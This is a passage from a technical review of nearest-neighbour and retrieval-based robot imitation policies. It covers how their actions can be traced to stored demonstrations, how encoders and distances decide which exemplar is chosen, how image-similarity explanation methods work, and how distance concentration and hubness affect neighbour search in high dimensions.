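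Other refinements lengthen the trace but barely improve performance. The 91.7% version uses temporal ensembling: it retrieves a new action chunk at every step and averages the actions that recent chunks predicted for the current moment. If five chunks overlap, a single action can have 65 sources. Even the k = 1 version used this averaging, so it was not strictly a copying policy. Without temporal ensembling, the main version still succeeded in 91.1% of runs, a difference within the noise, so a designer who cares about tracing could reasonably leave it out.

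Replacing mode seeking with a plain weighted mean also made little difference, with success falling from 91.7% to 90.7%. The neighbours on LIBERO probably agree most of the time. In a separate check with the images-only version, the weighted mean of the eight nearest action chunks accounted for 78% of the variation in held-out expert actions, which would be surprising if the neighbours often disagreed. These results may not hold for a task like driving around an obstacle, where good experts pass on opposite sides.

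*Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026) recovers a single source in another way, by replacing the weighted average with a selector, trained by reinforcement learning, that picks one neighbour. The source is then as easy to name as in a copying policy, but the choice is harder to explain, because the exemplar doesn't have to be the nearest one and the reason for choosing it lies in the selector's fitted weights.

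### Demonstrations as curves

Combining several neighbours does not always improve performance. In *Geometry-Aware Policy Imitation*, Li, Darwiche and colleagues (2026) tested their policy with 1, 3, 5 and 10 demonstrations combined at each step on PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The four settings performed almost equally well across a wide range of store sizes, so limiting each action to a single source demonstration did not noticeably reduce performance on that task.

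The policy differs from VINN in treating each demonstration as a continuous path instead of a set of separate frames. For demonstration i, it finds the nearest recorded state and computes

πᵢ(x) = λ₁ uᵢ − λ₂ ∇dᵢ(x)

where uᵢ is the velocity that the expert had at that state, dᵢ(x) is the distance from the robot to the path, and ∇dᵢ(x) is the direction in which this distance increases fastest. The first term moves the robot along the path, and the second pulls it back towards the path. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each and may vary with the distance.

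Suppose an expert drove due east at 0.5 metres per second and the robot is 0.2 metres north of the expert's path. If λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ equals the distance, the robot moves east at 0.5 metres per second and south at 0.2 metres per second. The eastward part is a recorded action. The expert never drove south, so the southward part is not a recorded action, though it depends on where the expert was. The policy therefore does more than copy, even with one demonstration, and a trace should show the two parts separately. The pull towards the path reduces some of the drift that copying does not correct, which may also explain why extra demonstrations helped so little on PushT. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

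When the policy uses several demonstrations, it combines their outputs πᵢ with softmax weights, as in the LIBERO policy. The parameter β is an inverse temperature, so a large β concentrates the weight on the nearest demonstration. Li and colleagues claim that the policy branches towards the nearest demonstrated option "instead of averaging conflicting actions". This holds if the policy uses one demonstration, as several of their image-based versions do, or if β is large enough. With several demonstrations and a small β, the formula is an ordinary weighted average. The largest β they tried on PushT was 0.1, which is a temperature of 10. With that value, the recorded turns in the example with A and B average to −0.01.

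They tested four values of β between 0.0001 and 0.1, and the score changed little. However, they had scaled every coordinate to lie between 0 and 1, so distances on PushT are small and all four values give nearby demonstrations almost equal weights. The test therefore shows that the policy works with nearly equal weights, but not how it behaves when demonstrations conflict.

Li and colleagues also call the policy interpretable, because the distances reveal which demonstrations influence the current action and the action is a sum of demonstrated motions and corrections. That is a fair description of the basic formula. Several variants that they describe for PushT complicate it:

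- One smooths the motion by blending each new action with the previous smoothed one. If each contributes half, an action computed three steps ago still supplies about 6% of the current one.
- Another rejects an action that is too similar to a recent one and takes the next-best candidate.
- Another searches only a random subset of the demonstrations at each step, which sometimes helped the robot escape when it was stuck.
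- Another adds random noise to the robot's position before searching.

With these additions, the current position and the store alone no longer determine the action. A trace would also need to record the recent actions and the random draws. Otherwise, someone who repeated the search later could get a different list of demonstrations.

### Coefficients below zero

In all the averages so far, a larger weight means that the action lies closer to that exemplar's action. This is not true of Behavior Predictive Control, the policy described in *Training-free Behavior Cloning*. It looks for a combination of recordings that reproduces what has just happened to the robot, then applies the same combination to what the experts did next.

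The store holds short windows cut from demonstrations. In most of the simulated tasks, each window contains ten steps of history, made up of observations and actions, and the ten actions that followed. To act, the policy takes the following steps:

1. It compares the robot's own recent history, z, with the stored histories and retrieves a set of similar windows.
2. It finds one coefficient gᵢ for each window, such that the coefficients sum to one and the combined histories come as close as possible to z. A penalty discourages large coefficients.
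3. It multiplies the next action in each window by that window's coefficient and adds up the results.
4. It adds a correction from a separately fitted model, and the robot executes this one action before the process starts again.

The coefficients may be negative. This lets the policy extend a trend beyond the recordings, which a weighted average with positive weights cannot do. For a simple case, reduce each history to a single number. Two stored histories are 1.0 and 1.1, and the robot's own is 1.5. Without the penalty, the coefficients must satisfy

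g₁ + g₂ = 1  and  1.0 g₁ + 1.1 g₂ = 1.5

and the only solution is g₁ = −4 and g₂ = 5. If the expert's next actions were speeds of 0.20 and 0.25, the policy outputs −4 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.25 = 0.45. This continues the straight line through the two recordings. VINN's formula would give about 0.23 for the same data, since its output can't leave the range from 0.20 to 0.25.

If the trend really is a straight line, 0.45 is the better answer, but the calculation is fragile. Had the second expert driven at 0.26 instead of 0.25, the output would have been 0.50, so the policy magnifies a discrepancy of 0.01 fivefold. The paper proves a bound on the error that reflects this. When the coefficients sum to one and the expert's behaviour varies smoothly,

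error ≤ ‖J(Hg − z)‖ + (βρ²/2) Σᵢ|gᵢ|

Here Hg − z is the part of the robot's history that the combination fails to reproduce, and J measures how much this mismatch affects the action. In the second term, β (unrelated to the β of Li and colleagues) measures how sharply the expert's behaviour can bend, and ρ is the distance to the farthest retrieved history. The sum of the absolute coefficients is 1 for any average with positive weights and 9 in the example. Large coefficients can remove the first term but increase the second.

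The penalty trades one against the other. If it equals 0.01 times the Euclidean norm of the coefficients, the coefficients in the example become about −2.6 and 3.6. The combined history is then 1.36 instead of 1.5, and the output speed falls to 0.38. How far the policy extrapolates therefore depends partly on the penalty weight that the designer chose.

### What it means for an exemplar to contribute

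The first window contributed to the speed of 0.45, but its coefficient is −4, so the robot would have driven slower if that expert had driven faster. The policy uses the recording as a reference point for measuring a trend and doesn't imitate it in the ordinary sense. An engineer who finds a dangerously fast demonstration with a large negative coefficient would be wrong to blame it for the robot's speed, because the demonstration's speed lowered the robot's.

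The paper's own illustration makes this mistake easy because it leaves out the signs of the coefficients. It shows a drone's flight next to the retrieved demonstrations and colours each segment by the relative size of its coefficient, |gᵢ| / Σⱼ|gⱼ|. In the example, the two windows would have shares of 44% and 56%. These are close to the earlier weights of 45% and 55% on exemplars B and A, although both of those exemplars pull the action towards their own and one of these windows pushes it away. A usable trace has to keep the signs, and preferably the histories too, so that a reader can tell when the policy has gone outside the recorded range.

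The correction makes the action even harder to trace fully. To compute it, the policy transforms the observations and actions in the retrieved windows with fixed random functions, averages the results and multiplies the average by a matrix of fitted weights. The researchers fit these weights to the errors that remain when the coefficients alone are used to predict the experts' actions across all the demonstrations. A demonstration can therefore affect the robot's action even if none of its windows are retrieved. Because the fit is a form of linear regression, one could in principle write the correction as a sum over every training example, but the trace would then include the entire store.

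This correction is not a minor adjustment. The researchers tested the policy on eight simulated tasks with 300 runs each and then removed one component at a time:

| Version | Mean success | Success on the Stack task |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy | 73% | 95% |
| Plain average of neighbours instead of fitted coefficients | 63% | 89% |
| Simple distance instead of the fitted one for retrieval | 65% | 89% |
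| No correction | 42% | 6% |

The coefficients improve on a plain average by ten points, which supports the idea behind them. However, the part of the action that they trace to particular windows succeeds by itself in only 42% of runs, and almost never on Stack. On Hammer, removing the correction lowered success only from 99% to 94%, so the coefficients may explain some behaviours fairly well and others poorly. Success rates don't show how large the correction is at a typical step, because a small adjustment at the moment of grasping could decide the whole run. Recording the correction separately in the trace would at least reveal its size.

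*Training-free Behavior Cloning* claims that the method makes it possible to "causally trace policy outputs back to the source training data", which is right in a narrow sense. If someone changes the next action in one retrieved window and holds everything else fixed, the output changes by that window's coefficient times the change. In practice, the same action is also part of the history in later windows from that demonstration, so editing it can alter which windows the policy retrieves and the coefficients it computes. The fitted distance and the correction also depend on the whole store, and they still reflect the unedited demonstration until someone refits them.

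None of the paper's experiments tests the causal claim. They measure success rates, computing time and the value of each component, but the researchers do not report changing or removing a demonstration and checking whether the robot's actions changed as expected from the trace. They report that refitting takes between 30 seconds and five minutes, so such a test would have been quick.

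## How the encoder and the distance decide which exemplar is chosen

The two-exemplar robot turned left because exemplar A, at (1, 0), was nearer than exemplar B, at (0, 1.2). Suppose the designer halves the second coordinate before computing distances, perhaps because the sensor on that axis is less reliable. A's distance stays at 1.0, but B's falls from 1.2 to 0.6, so B is now nearer. The robot turns right, even though its position and the stored exemplars haven't changed. Multiplying the second coordinate by anything below about 0.83 reverses the action.

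A distance that adds up differences in several features depends on feature scaling, which determines, for example, how many centimetres of position count as much as ten degrees of wrist rotation. Keeping the original units is also a choice of scale, because someone chose those units. A common remedy is to convert each feature to a z-score by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Typical variation then counts equally for every feature, so an irrelevant feature has as much influence as an important one.

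### Distances built from several inputs

A robot that follows instructions has more to compare than a position. The LIBERO policy in *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* computes a separate distance for each kind of input, including camera images, robot state, language and elapsed time, and adds them up:

d(q, i) = Σᵣ (wᵣ / sᵣ) dᵣ(q, i)

Here q is the query, i is a stored entry and r runs over the inputs. The scale sᵣ makes the inputs comparable, and the weight wᵣ sets how much each one counts. For images, robot state and time, sᵣ is the median distance between two stored entries from the same task. For language, it is the median distance between two different instructions.

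Without such scaling, inputs with long embeddings would tend to dominate the distance, since a sum over a thousand squared differences is usually larger than a sum over eight. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* deals with this by applying z-scores to each embedding and giving every input equal influence.

Giving each input equal influence is not always best, though. *COLLAGE* (2025) describes a method that retrieves demonstrations to train a network rather than to act from them directly. In its real-world tasks, retrieving by language worked well for scrubbing a plate, and retrieving by object shape worked well for stacking Lego. Combining the inputs with weights chosen for each task did better than any single input.

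The LIBERO policy's retrieval settings come from an automatic search for the highest success rate. A large weight chosen this way means only that the policy did well with it. The scales also depend on the store, so deleting some demonstrations and rebuilding it can shift the medians and slightly change every later distance.

### Why one exemplar beat another

Because the total is a sum, an engineer can split it exactly by input. To explain a selection, the engineer should split the gap between the chosen exemplar and the runner-up, as in this invented case:

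| Input | Chosen exemplar | Runner-up | Runner-up minus chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Robot state | 0.30 | 0.55 | +0.25 |
| Language | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.15 | +0.15 |

Robot state decided this choice, since the runner-up's image was the closer match. Someone who saw only the chosen exemplar's column might wrongly think that vision mattered most, because it makes up 60% of that exemplar's distance. The split also shows how firm the choice was. If the designer cut the weight on robot state to less than 40% of its present value, the runner-up would win.

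Language contributed nothing to this gap, but it may have ruled out thousands of entries with other instructions. In the LIBERO experiments, success fell from 91.7% to 64.6% when the policy was made to ignore the instruction. Most of the drop came from ten tasks that share one scene, where the camera can't show which task the robot should do. Success on those tasks fell from 97.6% to 8.8%, while on another set of ten it hardly changed.

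Removing the robot state, by contrast, lowered performance by only 0.3 points, which is within the noise. An input can therefore decide individual selections, as in the table, yet make little difference to performance, for instance because the two leading candidates usually record similar actions. Ablations like these measure an input's average effect on performance and cannot replace the split for a particular action.

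When a policy combines 13 exemplars, the relevant comparison is between the last exemplar included and the first one left out. The LIBERO policy allows only one exemplar per demonstration, so it may also leave out a very close frame because an even closer one from the same demonstration is already included.

One optional feature of the policy, which doesn't fit the table, multiplies an entry's distance by a factor below one if the entry continues the recording matched at the previous step. With a factor of 0.8, the distance of a runner-up that continues that recording would drop from 1.15 to 0.92, making it the nearest entry. The policy would then choose it because it continues the last match, and a trace should record that reason separately from similarity.

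### The network inside the distance

The "vision" row is harder to explain than the others. An engineer can split the robot-state row into quantities such as joint angles and find, say, that the elbow contributed most. The LIBERO policy compares images using ResNet-18, a network trained to classify photographs, which produces a 4 × 4 grid of features for each camera. The squared distance between two grids is a sum over the cells, so an engineer could find which cell contributed most. However, the features in a cell have no names, and each depends on an area of the picture larger than the cell. A large difference in one cell could come from a cup's colour, its position or a shadow.

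With a learned encoder, copying the action is still simple, but the choice of which exemplar to copy depends on the fitted weights of an opaque network.

Comparing pixels directly would avoid this, but success fell to 57.2% in the LIBERO experiments when raw images of 16 × 16 pixels replaced the ResNet features. The policy still succeeded in 91.0% of runs on the ten tasks that share one scene, but in none on the tasks where the robot must pick the right item from several small ones. At that resolution, a small object probably covers too few pixels to affect the distance much.

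Raw pixels can be enough for a narrower job. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* reports that a robot arm using images of the same size moved a bag of beans onto a drawer in 36 of 40 trials, and opened a drawer, put a sponge inside and closed the drawer in 38 of 40. Each store covered only one task. The policy used a linear model to predict future actions from each recent history, pixels included, and treated two histories as close if their predictions were similar, rather than comparing the pixels directly. A linear model is easier to inspect than a deep network, but its fitted weights still determine which pixels affect the distance.

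A distance may depend on the wrong features even when people can see exactly how it is calculated. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied a detector that flags faulty products by their pixel distance from pictures of good ones. The squared distance is a sum over pixels, so each pixel's contribution can be calculated exactly. Most of the score came from real defects, but a noticeable part came from the background, which the researchers traced to very fine detail in the images. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths away such detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

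This matters for robots because the Action Lookup Table decides whether to act at all using the same kind of score, which measures closeness to stored examples. A routine change to the camera software could alter those scores even if the stored examples stayed the same. In the factory case, the readable distance let the researchers find the cause of the problem and largely fix it by blurring the images first.

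A designer also cannot rely on an encoder's general reputation. Replacing ResNet-18 with a version of DINOv2, a more recent general-purpose encoder, lowered success on LIBERO by 8.3 points.

### Right task, wrong moment

*How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* includes a case in which the encoder failed badly but the retrieved exemplars would still have looked reasonable. The researchers used several vision-language-action models' internal representations of camera images as embeddings for a plain lookup. With embeddings from one of these models, π0, the lookup succeeded in 86.9% of runs before the model was fine-tuned on LIBERO and in 17.9% afterwards.

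The researchers measured each frame's progress through its demonstration, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and compared it with that of the frame's nearest neighbour from another demonstration of the same task. The median difference in progress rose from 0.028 to 0.052 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned embeddings had collapsed into one cluster per task, so the neighbours still came from the right task but more often from the wrong phase of it.

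With a median gap of 0.052, half of the neighbours were off by more than about half a second in a ten-second demonstration. A robot that closes its gripper half a second early can miss the cup, and its next observation will then be one that no expert produced. The paper describes the larger gap only as consistent with the collapse in success and doesn't show that it was the whole cause. In another model, Evo-1, the gap instead shrank from 0.031 to 0.022 after fine-tuning, and success with its embeddings rose from 62.1% to 87.1%.

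Suppose an engineer traces an action chosen by the lookup that used the fine-tuned π0 embeddings. The trace leads to a recording of the right task, in the right kitchen, with the arm near the right cup. It looks plausible and correctly identifies the source of the action, but the exemplar was the wrong one to copy. Checking that the task matches would not reveal the error, because this lookup searched only demonstrations of the instructed task, so even an encoder that produced random numbers would pass. A more useful trace would record each neighbour's progress through its demonstration, since matches that jump from the middle of a task to the end and back are probably a sign of bad retrieval.

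After the same fine-tuning, the complete π0 model still succeeded in 71.9% of runs, even though distances between its embeddings were no longer a good way to choose exemplars. An encoder can therefore be part of a working neural policy and still be a poor basis for retrieval.

Embeddings of this kind also make the split by input unreliable. In π0, the image representation can draw on the instruction as well as the picture. If a designer used it for the "vision" part of a distance, that part would also contain some language information, and the row labels in the table above would be inaccurate.

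### Checking an encoder against the experts' actions

A designer would like to detect a bad encoder before it controls a robot. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* proposes a measure called Local Action Consistency (LAC), which tests whether observations with similar embeddings were followed by similar actions. It uses queries from demonstrations kept out of the store, for which the expert's action chunk is known:

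LAC@k(q) = 1 − [ (1/k) Σ_{i∈Nₖ(q)} ‖a_q − aᵢ‖² ] / [ (1/|C(q)|) Σ_{j∈C(q)} ‖a_q − aⱼ‖² ]

In this formula, a_q is the expert's action chunk at the query, Nₖ(q) is the set of the k nearest entries, and C(q) is the set of all stored entries from the same task. The numerator is the average squared difference between the expert's actions and those of the neighbours. The denominator is the same average over the whole task. A score of 1 means the neighbours' actions match the expert's exactly, and 0 means they are no closer on average than those of entries drawn at random from the task.

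Suppose the expert turned left (−1), and half of the stored entries for the task are left turns and half are right turns (+1). The average squared difference from the expert's action over the task is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. If the actions in the two nearest entries are −1 and −0.8, their average squared difference is (0 + 0.04)/2 = 0.02, and LAC is 1 − 0.02/2 = 0.99. If one is a left turn and the other a right turn, LAC is 1 − 2/2 = 0.

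The measure detected the π0 failure. The fine-tuned π0 embeddings scored 0.55, while all others scored between 0.76 and 0.88. No robot had to move to obtain these scores, in the real world or in simulation.

LAC was less good at choosing between reasonable encoders. Its Pearson correlation with retrieval success was 0.78 when the fine-tuned models, whose training had included the held-out demonstrations, were left out. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and a few very bad encoders can raise it. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order, was 0.61. The researchers therefore say that LAC does not reliably rank encoders of similar quality. The π0 embeddings are also the only severe failure in the comparison, so it is uncertain how many others LAC would detect.

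LAC can also give a good encoder a low score. In the obstacle example, if experts pass equally often on either side, an encoder that finds perfectly matching situations will return both turns and score about 0, although either turn would have been safe to copy. A high score does not show that any particular match was good, because LAC is an average over many queries.

The researchers also used LAC as a training target to adjust the encoder in their 93.0% version. They credit the adjustment with the whole 4.3-point gain over the images-only version, but the 93.0% version also has the extra inputs and averaging of the 91.7% version. The adjustment itself seems to have added only 1.3 points, barely more than the margin of error.

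When the distance is trained on actions, two frames may be close because experts did similar things in them, even if the frames look different to a person. This is sensible for control, but it makes comparing the frames a less reliable way to understand why the policy chose that exemplar.

### Which parts of an image drive a match

An engineer who suspects that a red shelf caused a match would want to know how much the shelf contributed. Most methods for highlighting the important parts of an image were designed for classifiers, which have a single input. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, explains that these methods are not enough for similarity scores, which are computed by multiplying two embeddings. The effect of a feature in one input therefore depends on what is in the other, so an explanation has to assign scores to pairs of features.

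Suppose an encoder outputs a single number for each picture, and similarity is the product of two outputs. In the query picture, the shelf adds 3 to the output and the cup adds 1. In the stored picture, the shelf adds 2 and the cup adds 1. The similarity is 4 × 3 = 12. Of this, 6 comes from the shelf in both pictures and 1 from the cup in both. The remaining 5 comes from pairing the shelf in one picture with the cup in the other, so the match depends mostly on the shelf.

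Real encoders do not simply add up objects. Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, which works backwards through the network layer by layer and divides the similarity between two images among pairs of patches. They found that PubMedCLIP, an encoder for medical images, matched chest X-rays of Covid-19 patients because of text printed on the images. CLIP, a widely used encoder trained on images with captions, matched pictures of two garbage trucks partly because of a logo in the corner of each picture.

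They tested the logo finding by intervening. When they added the logo to every truck picture in the test, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP's embeddings fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. After they removed the parts of the encoder that responded most to text, accuracy on the same pictures was 85.0%. This is good evidence that BiLRP had found something the encoder used.

A simpler approach is to cover parts of an image and see how the distance changes. Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, make 1,000 versions of one image, each with random regions covered, and measure each version's distance to a fixed reference. They then compare the regions left visible in the closest tenth of the versions with those in the farthest tenth. For a bee compared with a fly, the resulting map showed that the wings brought the two images closer and the stripes pushed them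 apart.

Their tests give partial support. The maps changed little when the researchers changed the image slightly, and lost their structure when the researchers scrambled the network's weights, as expected if the maps reflect the network. They also deleted regions in the order given by the map for the bee and the fly. Deleting the regions that pushed the images apart brought the embeddings much closer together. But deleting the regions that supposedly brought them together, which are the ones that matter for explaining a match, had about as little effect as deleting regions at random. The map can also depend on the settings. When Meijer and Bos compared a picture of a car with the caption "a bicycle", the map highlighted the wheels if at most a tenth of the picture was left visible, and the body of the car if more was.

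Part of the difficulty is that an image with half its regions covered is unlike anything the encoder saw in training. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, therefore edit the embeddings instead of the pictures. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each embedding as a sum of recurring components, which they call concepts. To find out how much concept k matters to the similarity f between embeddings a and b, they remove it from each in turn and add up the two changes:

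eₖ = [f(a, b) − f(a without k, b)] + [f(a, b) − f(a, b without k)]

They tested this on collages of four small pictures, where they knew exactly what any two collages had in common. Removing the shared concepts from one collage lowered its similarity to the other in 86% to 95% of pairs, depending on the measure and on how much the collages differed. A linear model also predicted the similarity of two images from their concept scores with a mean R² above 0.87, so the full set of 1,500 scores retains most of the information in the similarity. But a person would look at only the top few scores. The concepts also have no names, so the person has to guess what each one means from the image crops that activate it most.

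Robots often work among several objects, which makes single heatmaps less useful. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of image-text matches on composite pictures of up to four objects, with captions that named them. They measured how much of each explanation linked the right words to the right parts of the picture. With four objects, methods that give each word or patch a single score achieved 0.28 to 0.37, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, while methods that score pairs achieved 0.81 to 0.92. Their own method needed about two million similarity scores per explanation, so an engineer could use something like it to investigate a disputed action afterwards, but hardly to explain every action a robot takes.

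All four groups developed or tested their explanations on material such as photographs, clothing and X-rays, not on robot retrievals. The explanations show why images match, not why one exemplar was chosen over another. For embeddings compared by cosine similarity, an engineer could get closer to explaining that choice by computing one explanation for the query and the chosen exemplar and another for the query and the runner-up, then subtracting the second from the first. A red shelf that appears in all three images might dominate both explanations and then largely cancel out, leaving the features that separated the two candidates.

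## What many input dimensions do to nearest neighbours and their explanation

The robot with two exemplars compares two numbers, ZIP compares 1,024, and a policy that matches whole camera images may compare many more. As the number of features grows, the nearest exemplar can be only slightly nearer than the others. A person looking at that exemplar also has more features to choose from when guessing why it matched.

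### Why distances bunch together

The effect is easiest to calculate when the query and the exemplars are random points, each with d coordinates chosen independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In one coordinate, the squared difference between two such points has a mean of 1/6. The mean of its square is 1/15, so its variance is 1/15 − 1/36 = 7/180. The squared Euclidean distance D² adds up d of these terms:

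mean of D² = d/6,  variance of D² = 7d/180

The distance D is therefore about √(d/6). A small change in D² changes D by that amount divided by 2D, so the standard deviation of D is about

√(7d/180) / (2√(d/6)) ≈ 0.24

The d cancels out. Distances get longer as dimensions are added, but their spread stays the same, so the relative spread shrinks as 0.59/√d.

| Dimensions d | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
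|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 48% |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.24 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 12.9 | 0.24 | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 40.8 | 0.24 | 0.6% |

This is called distance concentration. (The approximation is poor for very few dimensions, so the first row gives exact values.)

### Near-ties and a noisy input

Suppose a store holds 10,000 random points with 10,000 coordinates each. The nearest exemplar to a query, A, would typically be at a distance of 39.96, and the second nearest, B, at 40.02. A trace that rounds to one decimal place would record 40.0 for both. The policy still copies A, so the source of the action is still known exactly, but the only reason A was selected over B is that it was 0.15% closer.

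Slight noise in the input can reverse such a choice. B overtakes A if the noise moves the query towards B, along the direction from A to B, by more than

(‖q − B‖² − ‖q − A‖²) / (2‖A − B‖)

A and B are about 40.8 apart, so the margin here is 4.8/81.6, or about 0.06. If a sensor adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every coordinate, the query moves along any given direction by a random amount with the same standard deviation. This choice would nearly always stay the same. But many queries have smaller margins, and a rough calculation suggests that the noise would change the nearest exemplar about 15% of the time.

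Near-ties also occur in two dimensions, where they are usually harmless. With 10,000 random points in a unit square, the nearest is typically 0.005 from the query and the second nearest 0.0075, so the same noise would change the nearest exemplar almost every time. But the old and new exemplars would be within a few hundredths of each other, and an expert probably did much the same thing in both places. In 10,000 dimensions, A and B are as far apart as any two random points, so their recorded actions may be completely different.

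An engineer who later investigates an action may therefore get a different exemplar if they run the search on a compressed copy of the camera image. If the trace includes the distance to the second-nearest exemplar, the engineer can tell whether to expect such a mismatch.

Averaging over several exemplars makes the action less sensitive to a single swap but also makes the weights less informative. With VINN's formula, the thirteenth-nearest of these random points would get more than 80% of the nearest point's weight.

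### When the theorem applies

Uniform random points are a special case, but Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved that distances concentrate under much broader conditions. They take a fixed number of stored points, drawn independently from one distribution, and a query chosen independently of them. Let d_m be the distance from the query to a stored point when there are m dimensions. The theorem requires that, for some positive number p,

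Var( d_mᵖ / E[d_mᵖ] ) → 0 as m grows

Then, for every ε > 0, however small,

P[ farthest distance ≤ (1 + ε) × nearest distance ] → 1

The proof starts by dividing d_mᵖ by its mean. The result has mean 1, and the condition makes its variance approach 0, so it is almost certainly close to 1. Since the number of stored points is fixed, this holds for all of them at once, including the nearest and the farthest, so the ratio of their distances approaches 1. Random points in the cube meet the condition with p = 2, because the variance is then (7d/180)/(d/6)² = 1.4/d.

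The theorem does not require independent coordinates. Beyer and colleagues give an example in which every coordinate is correlated with every other and later coordinates vary more than earlier ones, and the distances still concentrate. In their simulations with a million points, this data behaved almost the same as uniform data. For uniform data, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, roughly ten times as far in ten dimensions, and only four times as far in 20.

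They call a query unstable for a given ε if most stored points lie within 1 + ε times the distance from the query to its nearest neighbour. The query in the 10,000-dimensional example is unstable even for ε = 0.05. Searching faster doesn't improve the quality of the answer, which *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* treats as a more fundamental issue than performance.

The theorem assumes a fixed number of points, so more data would eventually help, but the amount needed can be impractically large. For random strings of m bits, Beyer and colleagues note that queries become stable only when the number of stored points approaches 2ᵐ, which for 100 bits is more than 10³⁰.

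### Fewer dimensions than numbers

Robot recordings differ greatly from random points. If a fixed camera films an arm with seven joints and one cup on a table, each image may contain a hundred thousand pixels. But if the lighting and background never change, ten numbers determine every image: seven joint angles, two coordinates for the cup and one for its rotation. The number of independent ways in which data vary is called their effective or intrinsic dimension.

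One can estimate the effective dimension of stored data by counting the exemplars within a small radius of a point. In m-dimensional data, this count grows roughly as the m-th power of the radius. If doubling the radius multiplies the count by eight, the effective dimension is about three.

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, estimated it for 50 real datasets. Most had far fewer effective dimensions than recorded features, but a few had a great many:

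| Dataset | Recorded features | Estimated effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| mfeat-factors (handwritten digits) | 216 | 8 |
| isolet1 (spoken letters) | 617 | 14 |
| ovarian-61902 (biomedical data) | 15,154 | 10 |
| movie-reviews (text) | 11,885 | 55 |
| mini-newsgroups (text) | 7,827 | 3,226 |

Nearest neighbours can stay distinct when the effective dimension is low. Beyer and colleagues simulated points on a two-dimensional plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions, and the contrast between near and far points stayed similar to the contrast in ordinary low-dimensional data. Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved the converse of the 1999 theorem, showing when distances do not concentrate. They applied this result to linear latent variable models, in which hidden quantities, such as the position of a cup, generate the measured ones.

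Neighbours can still be useful when the ratio of farthest to nearest distance is low. Suppose each of the d pixels depends on the cup's position and also has independent noise with variance s². The noise adds about 2s²d to every squared distance. Because this amount is nearly the same for every exemplar, it brings the ratio closer to 1 but leaves the ranking unchanged. The differences caused by the cup grow in proportion to d, while the random part of the noise term grows only as √d. More pixels therefore make the ranking more reliable, if each new pixel is as informative about the cup as the old ones.

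The LIBERO results suggest that good embeddings benefit from this. The policy compared thousands of numbers per image, yet its neighbours' actions predicted most of the variation in the experts' actions, which would be very unlikely if the neighbours were close to arbitrary. This evidence is indirect and covers only one set of tasks, so a designer would still have to check the embeddings used for another robot.

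Clustered data is a partial exception. Beyer and colleagues explain that if a query falls inside a tight cluster of exemplars, that cluster is clearly closer than everything else, but the choice of one exemplar within it soon becomes meaningless as dimensions are added. They recommend returning the whole cluster. A trace could then correctly identify the kind of situation, such as "gripper approaching the cup", even though the choice of a particular demonstration was nearly arbitrary. This may be part of why the fine-tuned π0 embeddings failed, since they formed one cluster per task and the right phase of the task had to be found within the cluster.

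If the query falls outside all the clusters, the theorem applies even to the choice of cluster. Such queries are out of distribution, which is where something is most likely to go wrong and where an investigator is most likely to consult the trace.

Beyer and colleagues also examined about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers derived from its colours. For 15% of queries, at least half of the images were no more than three times as far from the query as the nearest image. They left open whether the matches were meaningful and recommended evaluating them carefully. A designer can check a robot's stored examples in the same way, by sampling queries and comparing the distance to the nearest example with the median distance to all examples.

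### Exemplars that turn up everywhere

High dimensionality can also make a few exemplars neighbours of a large share of all queries. Radovanović and colleagues call these exemplars hubs. People working on music retrieval, speech recognition and fingerprint identification had already found hubs, mostly without explaining what caused them.

To find hubs, one counts how many queries have exemplar x among their k nearest:

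N_k(x) = number of queries whose k nearest exemplars include x

Suppose a log holds six queries with k = 2, and the retrieved pairs are AC, BC, CD, CE, AC and BD. C appears in five of the six traces, A, B and D appear in two each, and E appears in one. These counts add up to 12 because each query contributes two.

Radovanović and colleagues took 10,000 random points and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours (k = 5) of the other points. The average count is always 5, so they measured the skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few points have very high counts.

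| Dimensions | Skewness, uniform data | Skewness, normal data | Correlation of count with distance from the centre, uniform data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 | −0.80 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 | −0.87 |

The last column shows that in three dimensions, a point's distance from the centre of the data is almost unrelated to its count. In 100 dimensions, the hubs are the points nearest the centre, which have by far the highest counts.

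In any number of dimensions, a point near the centre of the data is closer on average to the other points than a point farther out is. This hardly matters in three dimensions, because even a query in a corner has plenty of exemplars close to it. In 100 dimensions no exemplar is close to the query and the distances to them differ only slightly, so a central exemplar's small advantage, which applies to every query, can determine which exemplar is nearest. For normally distributed data, Radovanović and colleagues proved that this advantage, measured as the difference in mean distance to the other points, keeps growing with the number of dimensions.

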